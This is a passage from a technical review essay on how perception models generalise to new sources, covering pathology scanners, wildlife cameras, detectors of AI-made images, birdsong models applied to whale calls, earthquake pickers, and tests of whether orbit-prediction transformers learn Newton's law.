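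A third option is to model how common each type of picture is in the training data and flag the rare ones. Suppose pictures have a single feature x, normally distributed with variance 1, whose mean is 0 for known pictures and 2 for unknown ones. The values x = 2 and x = −2 are equally rare among known pictures. But x = 2 is about 7.4 times as common among unknown pictures as among known ones, while x = −2 is about 400 times less common. A detector therefore can't determine which of the two to flag from rarity alone, and would also need information about the unknown pictures.

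Engineers can supply this knowledge by adding an "anything else" class with examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Another approach is to train the network to be uncertain about a broad collection of unfamiliar pictures. In one experiment, this improved the detection of most new kinds but reduced accuracy by more than ten points on familiar kinds whose appearance had changed. Li and colleagues therefore advise engineers to decide which ability they need. For example, a kennel owner would want her detector to flag a fox, but still output "bark" when one of her own dogs barked into a different recorder.

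## Observations across hospitals, cameras and image generators

Benchmark designers choose how their pictures differ from the training data. In the field, perception systems have to handle differences that nobody chose, such as when a hospital buys a new slide scanner, a biologist moves a camera to another valley, or a company releases a new image generator.

Field data show how much accuracy a system loses in real use and can reveal problems that no experimenter thought to test. They are much less useful for identifying the cause, because several conditions change at once. A new hospital usually has a different scanner, staining laboratory and patients, and any of these could explain a drop in accuracy.

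### Hospitals and the robustness index

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. A laboratory stains each slice, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei purple and most of the remaining tissue pink. A scanner then turns the stained slice into a digital image. Laboratories prepare stains differently and scanners reproduce colours differently, so the same disease can look different in images from different hospitals.

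Pathology foundation models are encoders pretrained, mostly without labels, on large collections of small patches from such images. Engineers then train classifiers on their representations, for example to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Without labels, nothing in the pretraining separates disease from staining. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that pretraining rewards a model for capturing any structure that recurs in the data, and a laboratory's colours recur on all its slides.

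To measure which of the two dominates, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. For each patch, they find the k patches with the most similar representations, its nearest neighbours. They count how many neighbours show the same cancer type and how many come from the same medical centre, add up both counts over all patches, and divide:

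R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

They used k = 50, but k = 5 is enough for an example. Suppose a patch shows breast cancer and comes from centre A, and these are its nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour | Cancer type | Centre | Same type? | Same centre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
| 3 | Breast | A | Yes | Yes |
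| 4 | Colon | A | No | Yes |
| 5 | Breast | B | Yes | No |

Three neighbours share the patch's cancer type and four share its centre. If every patch had the same counts, the index would be 3/4 = 0.75. A value above 1 means cancer type affects which patches are close together more than the centre does. Neighbours that match in both respects add to both counts, which pulls the index towards 1.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon, which scored 0.84. A linear classifier trained on Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre of 99.3% of the patches but the cancer type of only 83%.

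A classifier need not use all the information that a probe can extract from a representation, so the researchers also examined errors. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. When it misclassified a breast or colon patch, they checked which centres the neighbours responsible for the error came from. Both cancer types had patches from five centres, so about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre if the centre made no difference. The share was higher for all ten models, and for Phikon-v2 it was more than 95% among the closest neighbours. When a breast patch from centre A was misclassified as colon, it was typically because it resembled colon patches from centre A.

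This type of classifier is especially vulnerable because it cannot ignore the part of the representation that encodes the centre. A classifier with trained weights could learn to ignore it if doing so reduced error on the training data.

### A second index on another scale

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centres in a benchmark called PathoROB. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, report that the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Next to the earlier threshold of 1, this looks as if every model failed, but the PathoROB index uses a different scale. It leaves out neighbours that match in both respects and calculates a share:

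(same type, other centre) / [(same type, other centre) + (other type, same centre)].

In the example, only neighbour 5 counts in favour of cancer type, while neighbours 2 and 4 count in favour of the centre. The PathoROB index is therefore 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, compared with 0.75 on the older scale. The index runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences are equal at 0.5. A score of 0.877 means that biology clearly dominates, and even the lowest score, 0.463, is only slightly below 0.5.

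A model can score highly even though its representation still encodes the centre. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reproduces the published article's finding that linear probes could recover the centre of most patches from all the models. Ebbert and Della Corte report that models with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. They also found that standardising the colours and statistically correcting the representations, even in combination, did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

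### Fine-tuning on matched scans

Some researchers have tried to remove the influence of the channel by further training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses patches from the same spot of tissue, captured with several scanners and stains. Training makes the representations of matching patches more similar to each other than to those of other patches. Matching patches show the same tissue, so any difference between them must come from the channel, and no one needs to label the disease. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea while training a model for a particular task.

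Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned ten models to make them less sensitive to differences in scanning and staining. Every model improved, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. One of the three PathoROB datasets, Camelyon, contains lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, none of which supplied data for the fine-tuning. On this dataset, Phikon-v2's score rose from 0.019 to 0.702, but the older Phikon reached only 0.244.

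Filiot and colleagues also grouped Phikon-v2's representations of the Camelyon patches automatically and measured how well the groups matched the hospitals and the presence of a tumour, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The scores were 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour. After fine-tuning, they were 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for tumour.

In the original groups, patches from the three hospitals that used the same model of scanner formed a single cloud, while the other two hospitals, which each had a different scanner, formed their own clouds. Much of what looks like a difference between hospitals may therefore be a difference between scanners. Because some hospitals shared a scanner model, the fine-tuned models had to handle new hospitals, but not necessarily new models of scanner.

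The effect on practical tasks was smaller. Across the ten models, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on slide-level tasks such as tumour grading rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% improvement in overall performance, but that figure is based on the models' rankings, which can change a lot when scores are close together. Filiot works for Waiv, the company that released two of the fine-tuned models, so an independent test would be valuable.

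### Fragile samples behind the averages

Grisi and colleagues found that the PathoROB index leaves out many patches. On Camelyon, only 10–46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the model. Each of the others had no informative neighbours among its 11 nearest, usually because all 11 had the same diagnosis and came from the same centre as the patch itself. Two models' scores can therefore be based on largely different patches.

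As an alternative, they calculate a margin for every patch. They find the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other centres and the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same centre, then compare the average distances. The margin is positive if the patches with the same diagnosis are closer, and negative if the patches from the same centre are closer.

On Camelyon, 13 of 20 models had a positive median margin, meaning that biology dominated in the typical patch. But the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin in all 20 models, both on Camelyon and on the other two datasets. The share of patches without a positive margin ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, 0.20, but the share was 13% for Virchow2 and 22% for CONCH.

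A model with a negative margin can still support accurate diagnosis. Even with Hibou-L, a nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished tumours from normal tissue with 97% accuracy when it had examples from all the centres. Errors become more likely when centre and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, for example because one hospital contributed mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue. Grisi and colleagues report that linear classifiers lost less accuracy from such correlations when they used models with higher median margins.

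For comparison, the study included DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary images rather than tissue. It was the worst at recognising tumours, but its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models. Pretraining on tissue can evidently make both the laboratory's signature and the disease's more prominent.

Filiot and colleagues' index is a single pooled score, so it can't show whether fine-tuning also helped the worst tenth. Fine-tuning clearly reduced the problem on average, but a hospital would still need to know which of its patients' slides are in the fragile group.

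### Separating scanner, stain and patient

The most direct way to isolate the scanner's effect is to scan the same slides on several machines. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) cites an experiment of this kind in which the structure of the representations strongly reflected the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites another in which classifiers ranked patients about equally well across scanners, but their predicted probabilities shifted.

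The second result can lead doctors to miss disease even when AUC, the usual measure of ranking, is unchanged. AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease receives a higher score than a random patient without it. Suppose a classifier assigns cancer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to two patients who have cancer, and 0.4 and 0.2 to two who do not. If another scanner lowers all four by 0.15, the order and the AUC stay the same. But a doctor who investigates every patient above 0.5 would now miss the second patient with cancer, whose probability has fallen to 0.45.

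In the same experiment, neither a model's size nor the amount of pretraining reliably predicted its robustness, which is less encouraging than the correlation in the PathoROB study. However, PathoROB compares many centres that differ in several ways, while the repeated scans differ only in the machine used.

Older systems generalised less well. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained models on images from a single scanner to find dividing cells in breast tumours. A model that finds every dividing cell without false alarms has an F1 score of 1. The models' average F1 score was 0.683 on images from the scanner they were trained on and 0.325 on images from a different scanner.

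Results with foundation models are mixed. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* reports encouraging robustness for several models under controlled changes of stain and scanner on soft-tissue tumours. The models did particularly well when the training data included a few slides with varied staining, which takes far fewer resources than pretraining a new model. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* uses four simulated staining conditions to test 306 classifiers that detect a genetic feature of tumours. Accuracy under ordinary staining was only weakly related to robustness, so a hospital can't ensure robustness by choosing the most accurate classifier.

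Accuracy can fall on new patients even within one hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte used seven foundation models to classify patches from nine prostate slides by the appearance of their glands. The slides came from nine patients at a single institution. Accuracy was 72–80% when the examples came from the same slide as the test patches, and 47–60% when they came from the other eight slides. Part of this gap is unsurprising because neighbouring patches of one tumour are bound to look alike, and nine slides are too few for precise estimates. But the experiment shows that when accuracy drops at a new hospital, part of the drop may occur because the patients are new.

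It also shows that a model can represent the disease well even when a probe finds a lot of information about the particular source in its representations. HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on new slides, even though its representations revealed the identity of the slide more clearly than any other model's.

Hospitals also differ in how common each disease is. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading* therefore tests changes in slide appearance separately from changes in the frequency of each cancer grade, although data from a new hospital normally include both.

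### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Biologists use motion-triggered cameras to count wild animals. Each camera stays in one place, so hundreds of its pictures can share the same rocks and bushes, and a network trained on them can learn this background along with the animals.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained networks on animal pictures from some cameras and tested them on pictures from others. The error rate was about 19% at familiar cameras and 41% at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background, lowered the rates to about 8% and 20%, but the rate at new cameras was still more than twice as high. Other differences must therefore have contributed, such as camera angle, distance or lighting.

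Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) included a much larger collection, covering 182 species and 323 cameras, in *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks built from changes that occur in real use. Ordinary training gave an average F1 score of about 47 out of 100 on images from familiar cameras and 31 on images from new ones. Invariant risk minimisation and group DRO, two of the methods meant to keep only stable features, did worse than ordinary training on the new cameras.

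The average over species gives each species equal weight, which matters because cameras differ in the animals that pass them. Suppose a network correctly identifies 90% of deer and 50% of foxes. Its overall accuracy is 82% at a site where 80% of the animals are deer and the rest are foxes, but 58% at a site where those proportions are reversed, although it recognises each species equally well at both sites. The average over species is 70% at both. Averaging doesn't remove every effect of the species mix, since rare species may appear at only a few cameras, leaving the network few backgrounds to learn from.

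Large pretrained models raised the scores. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reported about 60 at familiar cameras and 46 at new ones with a large version of CLIP. This model did about as well at new cameras as the 2021 network did at familiar ones, but the gap hardly changed, falling from 16 points to 14. A biologist who plans to use the network at a new site would care more about the rise from 31 to 46. The gap is more informative about whether the network still depends on particular sites.

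### Detectors of AI-made images

Some perception systems must identify the type of source that produced their input. A detector of AI-made images, for example, must decide whether a picture came from an image generator or from a camera, a person or ordinary drawing software. Generators leave traces in the pixels, such as unusual textures or regular patterns from the step that enlarges a small internal array into a full picture. Detectors can learn these traces from examples, but new generators keep appearing.

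Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, tested this with scientific figures. They collected 72,965 real figures from published papers and used two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5, to make 150,807 artificial ones about the same research. One detector, Effort, had these accuracies:

| Artificial figures in the training data | Real figures | Nano Banana Pro figures | GPT-image-1.5 figures |
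|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro only | 99.72% | 97.57% | 28.40% |
| GPT-image-1.5 only | 99.92% | 51.95% | 98.99% |
| Both | 98.30% | 92.63% | 95.81% |

The 28.40% result means that the detector labelled almost 72% of the GPT figures as real. This comparison comes closer to isolating one change than most field data do. Both image generators worked from the same papers, and the researchers gave all the figures the same file format and matched their sizes, so the main difference was the generator.

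Other detectors had similar trouble. On average, the nine detectors in the study fell from 83.3% to 48.7% when they were trained on Nano Banana Pro figures and tested on GPT figures, and from 87.5% to 26.1% when the two were swapped. A detector called NPR recognised 87.69% of the GPT figures after training on Nano Banana Pro, but partly because it labelled too many figures as artificial, including about a third of the real ones.

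Effort may have recovered after training on both image generators because it learned something they have in common, or because it learned a separate fingerprint for each. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing it on a third image generator. Hu and colleagues stress that the improvement applies only to image generators the detector was trained on.

### Harder examples from one image generator

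In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors learn narrow fingerprints because their training images are too uniform. An image generator can produce far more varied images than it does with its usual settings. Their method, PROBE, searches this wider range for realistic pictures that the detector gets wrong, then trains the detector on them as examples of AI-made images.

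Across seven benchmarks, PROBE raised the balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 detector from 63.5% to 78.1% and that of a DINOv2-based detector from 87.4% to 93.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on real and AI-made images, so guessing gives 50%. PROBE's search used a single image generator in each case, while the benchmarks contained many others.

On five of the benchmarks, adding images from the same generator with its normal settings raised the ResNet-50's score from 62.9% to only 67.5%, compared with 76.0% for PROBE. Similarly, in the experiments on coloured digits, new combinations helped much more than additional pictures of the old ones.

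PROBE did not help everywhere. The ResNet-50 detector was still no better than guessing on images from BigGAN, DALL·E 2 and Adobe's Firefly. Even the DINOv2 detector, which scored above 90% on most image generators, reached only 66.8% on FLUX. An average over benchmarks can hide such failures, because many of the test images come from generators closely related to the one used in training.

### AI-made images in circulation

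Benchmarks usually obtain AI-made images directly from an image generator or from people who openly share them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *WildAIGC-Bench* from images that had circulated online in connection with news events, false claims or advertising. People checked the evidence for each image, such as a statement by its creator or a published investigation. The benchmark contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects.

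All ten specialised visual detectors had lower balanced accuracy on this collection than their averages on eight earlier benchmarks.

| Detector | Average on earlier benchmarks | WildAIGC-Bench | AI images recognised | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| Effort | 58.9% | 53.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |

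Most of the errors were AI images that the detectors classified as real. Adjusting thresholds would not solve this, because the detectors had also become worse at ranking AI images above photographs, with AUC falling by 7 to 45 points. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the study's 24 systems answered "real".

Yu and colleagues did not test PROBE, but their results are a reason to be cautious about its high scores. OmniAID did about as well as PROBE's DINOv2 detector on three benchmarks of online images that both studies used, averaging 96% to the detector's 93%, but OmniAID fell to 62.5% on the new collection.

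It is hard to say why the new collection is so difficult. Its images come from many unknown generators, some are edited rather than entirely fabricated, and many have passed through social media. The collection includes only images whose origin someone could document, so it may be easier or harder than the full range of images in circulation. The AI images came from 162 websites and the photographs from only 34, so the recording channel may differ between the two classes. A detector could gain or lose accuracy from this difference without learning anything about image generators.

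General-purpose AI models did better on average than the specialised detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, at 79.2%, and recognised 60% of the AI images while wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. The general-purpose models relied partly on context. Yu and colleagues tested 126 of the AI images both with the full post and as the picture alone. Without the rest of the post, the general-purpose models recognised 12.8 percentage points fewer images, while the visual detectors recognised 5 points more. Some of the general-purpose models may also have been trained on the images or reports about them.

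### Whether "AI-made" is a kind

On Boyd's account of natural kinds, a shared mechanism explains why something learned from some members holds for others. Image generators share some machinery, since they all use a neural network to turn an internal representation into pixels. The best evidence that this machinery leaves a common trace comes from the detector that Cao and colleagues started with. Its artificial training images all came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which makes images by gradually removing noise, yet it averaged 83.7% on seven generators that work in other ways. A detector that had learned only the fingerprints of Stable Diffusion 2.1 would not be much use on those generators. PROBE raised the average to 93.8%.

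Other results fit better with the idea that detectors learn a list of individual generators' fingerprints. Before any training on scientific figures, the nine detectors in SciFigDetect each classified at least 88% of the real figures correctly, but at most about 15% of the artificial ones. They apparently labelled any picture without a familiar trace as real. Cao and colleagues also tested detectors on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from a version trained further to make more realistic pictures. With the same prompts and settings, most detectors did much worse on the second version. If they had learned a trace common to all image generators, such a small change should have mattered less. The detector trained with PROBE remained accurate.

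"AI-made" therefore seems to cover a loose family of mechanisms, and how much of that family a detector recognises depends on its pretraining and the variety of its examples. The family's boundary is also unclear. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images in WildAIGC-Bench, and in 17 of these pairs most of the systems accepted both versions. Most of the pixels in such an edit can still come from a camera, so a single label for the whole picture partly misdescribes its source.

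Common ancestry keeps dogs similar, but no comparable process preserves the traces that image generators leave in their pictures. Detectors rely on differences between generated pictures and photographs, but developers want realistic pictures, and greater realism tends to remove those differences. If an image generator produced exactly the same range of pictures as a camera, no detector could distinguish the two using the pixels alone.

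Knowledge about the world would still help in some cases. WildAIGC-Bench includes a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model, rejected it and noted in its explanation that the real sign had survived the fire and that the letters and flames were irregular. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked consistent with a real fire. Checking an image against known events works whichever generator made it, but only if the model has the relevant knowledge and uses it.

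## Transfer from birdsong to whales and other new sound sources

Detectors of AI-made images often fail on generators that were missing from their training data, but results for animal sounds are more encouraging. Perch 2.0, a network that Google DeepMind trained mostly on birdsong, produces features that also separate whale calls. Whales are a new kind of source for this network, and the underwater microphones (hydrophones) that record them are a new recording channel.

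*Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes training data of 1.54 million recordings of 14,597 species, along with some general sounds. Birds account for 89% of the recordings and mammals for 1%. About a dozen recordings are of whales and dolphins, or a few dozen by another count from the same researchers. People made most of these on phones held above the water.

### Three training tasks

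Perch 2.0 takes a five-second clip and turns it into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. An encoder then reduces the spectrogram to 1,536 numbers. Training combined three tasks:

- Naming the species. A linear classifier uses the 1,536 numbers to identify which animals are in the clip.
- Self-distillation. A second classifier learns four typical patterns for each species and scores a clip by its best match. Its output might be 70% for one thrush and 25% for a close relative. The linear classifier then trains on these percentages, which contain more information than a single name.
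- Source prediction. Every recording counts as its own class, and the network has to identify which of the 1.5 million recordings a clip came from.

Source prediction can teach a network features that also describe sounds absent from its training recordings. It can do this even though it rewards the network for telling apart two recordings of the same species, which seems a poor way to learn about kinds. The network has only 1,536 numbers per clip, too few to use a separate one for each recording, so it has to represent them all with shared features, such as pitch, rhythm and how fast a note rises. 21 yes-or-no features could give every recording its own combination, since 2²¹ is about 2.1 million.

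A drawback of the task is that a recorder's hum runs through the whole recording, so it identifies the recording at least as well as the bird does. But a classifier trained on the features can still learn to ignore the hum, as with the staining colours in pathology models.

Source prediction may not have contributed much. It had a weight of 0.11 in the first phase of the chosen model's training and zero in the second, and van Merriënboer and colleagues report no comparison of models trained with and without it. They also trained a simpler model only to name species, using one of the four sound collections. With linear probes, this model averaged 83.7% on the classification tasks in BEANS, a benchmark of mostly animal sounds, compared with about 83.8% for Perch 2.0. Perch 2.0 had a larger advantage on detection tasks, but training to name species seems to account for most of the transfer.

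### The whale study

The same six researchers tested Perch 2.0 on underwater sounds in December 2025. Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, used three collections:

- DCLDE 2026 has over 200,000 labelled sounds from several hydrophone systems in the north-east Pacific, with an average length of 0.73 seconds. It provides three tasks: sorting sounds into orca, humpback, other biological and non-biological; telling five orca populations apart; and distinguishing orcas from humpbacks.
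- NOAA PIPAN has 30-second clips of six baleen whale species, unidentified whales and human noise.
- ReefSet has croaks, growls, waves and other sounds from coral reefs.

For each task, the researchers froze the encoder and computed its features for every clip. They drew 4, 8, 16 or 32 labelled clips per class at random, trained a linear probe on them, and tested it on the remaining clips. They repeated this five times with different draws and averaged the scores.

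The score was ROC-AUC, the same AUC as in the scanner example. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of orca clips found against the share of other clips wrongly flagged as orcas, as the threshold falls. The area under the curve is the share of pairs, each with one orca clip and one other clip, in which the orca clip scores higher. Suppose three orca clips score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two humpback clips score 0.6 and 0.2. The orca scores higher in five of the six orca–humpback pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5. With more than two classes, the researchers compared each class with all the others and averaged the results.

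These are the scores with 16 labelled clips per class:

| Model and its main training data | Species sounds | Orca populations | Orca or humpback | NOAA PIPAN | ReefSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perch 2.0 (mostly land animals) | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Perch 1.0 (birds) | 0.968 | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.905 | 0.970 |
| BirdNET 2.3 (birds and frogs) | 0.959 | 0.933 | 0.991 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
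| SurfPerch (birds and reefs) | 0.947 | 0.903 | 0.984 | 0.899 | 0.986* |
| Google's multispecies whale model (whales) | 0.914 | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.917* | 0.855 |

\* The model's training data included recordings from this collection.

The whale model had the lowest score of the five on all three DCLDE tasks, even though it had trained on orca recordings. It was competitive only on NOAA PIPAN, much of which was in its training data. The few whale recordings in Perch 2.0's training data can't be the main reason for its success, since Perch 1.0 trained only on bird recordings and did almost as well.

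The comparison doesn't show that birdsong is better training material than whale song, because the whale model is also smaller and learned far fewer classes. It has 4.1 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while Perch 1.0 has about 24 million. A larger network trained on as many labelled whale recordings as Perch 1.0 had of birds might do better than either model, but no such collection of whale recordings exists.

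### Good features under a poor readout

The whale model already had a classifier that turned its features into species scores. When Burns and colleagues used this classifier to separate orcas from humpbacks, its ROC-AUC was only 0.612. A new probe on the same features reached 0.954.

They suggest that the original readout had overfitted to a particular microphone or some other property of its training recordings. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the features include c, which is 1 for an orca-like call, and n, which is 1 for a noisy hydrophone. If every orca in the training data came from a noisy hydrophone and every humpback from a quiet one, a readout that computes c + 2n separates them perfectly. In new recordings, the two can vary separately:

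| New clip | c | n | Old readout, c + 2n | New probe, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, noisy hydrophone | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Orca, quiet hydrophone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humpback, noisy hydrophone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Humpback, quiet hydrophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old readout ranks the orca on the quiet hydrophone below the humpback on the noisy one, so it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for a ROC-AUC of 0.75. The new probe uses the same features and ranks all four correctly.

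Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation, and another is that most of the clips were much shorter than the whale model's three-second windows, which may have disturbed the old readout. Whatever the reason, an engineer who tested only the finished classifier would have concluded that the model was nearly useless for these recordings, although its features contained most of the information needed to classify them. A failure on new sources can therefore come from the readout alone, and a few labelled examples may be enough to repair it.

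### Why features from birdsong might work for whales

Burns and colleagues offer three explanations. One is scale, since larger models with more training data usually do better. BirdAVES, a model with 315 million parameters, scored 0.865 on orca populations, well below Perch 1.0, so model size alone can't explain the results. However, the two models differ in more than size, since BirdAVES learned mainly without labels.

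Another explanation is that telling apart thousands of bird species, some with very similar songs, requires features that capture small differences in sound. Van Merriënboer and colleagues tested this by training models on the same recordings with the species labels merged into broader groups. Average accuracy on the BEANS classification tasks fell from 83.7% with 10,906 classes to 82.0% with 2,398, 76.1% with 249 and 60.8% with 41. Since only the labels changed, they caused the loss. This is the best-supported of the three explanations, although the experiment did not measure the effect on the whale tasks separately.

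The last explanation is that birds and mammals produce sound in a similar way, by using a flow of air to make elastic tissue vibrate. On Boyd's account of natural kinds, a shared mechanism like this would make features carry over. But Perch 2.0 also scored 0.981 on reef recordings, where the classes include waves and human noise. A shared vocal mechanism can't explain success on waves, so much of what the network learned is probably useful for describing sounds in general. No experiment has separated the effect of the shared vocal mechanism from the effect of this more general learning.

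### Labels, hydrophones and model selection

Perch 2.0 needed a new probe, trained on labelled examples of each class, to recognise whales. The study therefore shows only that the model's features extend to new kinds of source.

The labelled clips were also drawn at random from the same recordings as the test clips, with no hydrophone held out. If certain orca populations appeared mostly on certain hydrophones, the probe could have scored well partly by recognising the hydrophone. Perch 2.0 might be especially good at this because training on source prediction favours features that identify a recording. A test on hydrophones that contributed no labelled clips would show how much the score depends on this. The experiment on nine prostate slides is a reason to expect a lower score on such a test.

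The researchers trained at least 400 versions of Perch 2.0 and picked the final one by its performance on 19 datasets, including all three underwater collections used to test it. This probably made Perch 2.0's scores slightly too high. This selection can't explain the main result, because Perch 1.0, which scored 0.968 on species sounds, dates from 2023, two years before the orca collection was published.

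A classifier with a high ROC-AUC can still produce many false alarms when calls are rare. Suppose one clip in 1,000 contains an orca call, and a biologist sets a threshold that catches 90% of those clips and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. In 100,000 clips, she would find 90 of the 100 with orca calls, along with about 5,000 false alarms.

### Earthquake detectors in new regions and in the laboratory

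Seismology offers a similar case. A neural network called a phase picker marks when an earthquake's fast P waves and slower S waves arrive at a seismometer. The source differs between earthquakes, but the same laws of elastic waves apply everywhere.

*Deep learning for seismic phase detection and picking in the aftershock zone* (2019) took a classifier trained on aftershocks of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and tested it on Oklahoma earthquakes probably caused by human activity. Accuracy was 87.5% overall, with more than 90% at two nearby stations but only 69.9% at a more distant one. Retraining the final layer on Oklahoma data, while keeping the 11 layers beneath it fixed, raised accuracy to 97.0% overall and 94.2% at the distant station, so most of the error came from the final layer, as with the whale model.

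*Which Picker Fits My Data?* (Münchmeyer and Woollam, 2022), a broader comparison of pickers, found that they transfer well between regions as long as the distances between earthquakes and seismometers stay similar, which fits the trouble at the distant station. The gap between the P and S waves grows with distance, so a distant station can record gaps outside the range a picker was trained on, even if the training data included that type of earthquake.

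A harder test changes the scale of the source. Rock cracking in a laboratory gives off tiny bursts of elastic waves, known as acoustic emissions. Yu, Cai and Liu (2026), in *Convergent representations of elastic-wave structure emerge across deliberately distinct seismic training routes*, applied four earthquake networks to recordings of these emissions without changing any weights, and used laboratory data only to set each network's detection threshold. The test used 2,073 recordings, each cut into one window containing a P wave and one from just before the wave arrived.

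Two of the networks, PNSN and SeismicXM, had balanced accuracies of 71% and 83%. Copies with random weights scored 51% and 54%, close to chance. The trained networks also located the wave, with a median error of about 33 samples in a window of 10,240. However, the wave was always in the middle of these windows, so a network that always predicted the middle would have had no error. Yu and colleagues therefore varied the wave's position in a further test, and all four networks did better than always predicting the middle.

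Here even the original readout worked on a new kind of source, a test the whale study did not attempt. But the task was much simpler. The windows without a wave contained only background noise, so a network that responded to any sudden burst would also have done well. Yu and colleagues suggest testing networks trained on other abrupt signals to see whether earthquake training matters. The recordings also came from a single laboratory collection.

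Another of their experiments shows that linear probes can score well even on features from an untrained network. They trained classifiers to judge the quality of processed seismograms, using features from SeismicXM and from copies with random weights. With 1% of the labels, or about 33 examples, the pretrained features gave a balanced accuracy of 74% and the random ones 67%. With all 3,257 labels, the scores were 84% and 85%, so pretraining no longer helped. Burns and colleagues did not include an untrained network in the whale study, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.977 came from Perch 2.0's training.

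Pretraining can also favour one task over another. Laurenti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Seismic Foundation Models More Than Glorified Feature Extractors?*, pretrained nine small networks on the same three million recordings and tested their frozen features on three tasks with data from other collections. No network was best at all three. They then took the network that was best at telling foreshocks from aftershocks and also trained it to fill in hidden parts of the recording. With about 100 labels, its precision at picking P waves rose by 6.9 points, but its accuracy on foreshocks and aftershocks fell by 9.6.

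The number of labels mattered here too. With about 100 labels, the best pretrained network classified foreshocks and aftershocks with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network built for that task. With the full set, the specialised network reached 99.2% and the pretrained one 96.7%. The whale study used at most 32 labelled clips per class, so it doesn't show whether Perch 2.0's features would still be a better choice than training a network on all 200,000 labelled sounds.

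## Tests of whether models learn physical laws or the motions they saw

Gravity acts by the same law on a falling apple, a thrown ball and an orbiting planet, so it is a clear example of a cause that many different sources share. The law also holds at speeds, masses and distances missing from the training data. A model that learned only the motions it was trained on could predict similar motions as accurately as one that learned the law, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart.

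### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately as ellipses without knowing what force produced them. Isaac Newton later supplied the force:

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance divides the force by four.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained the transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On solar systems outside the training set, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

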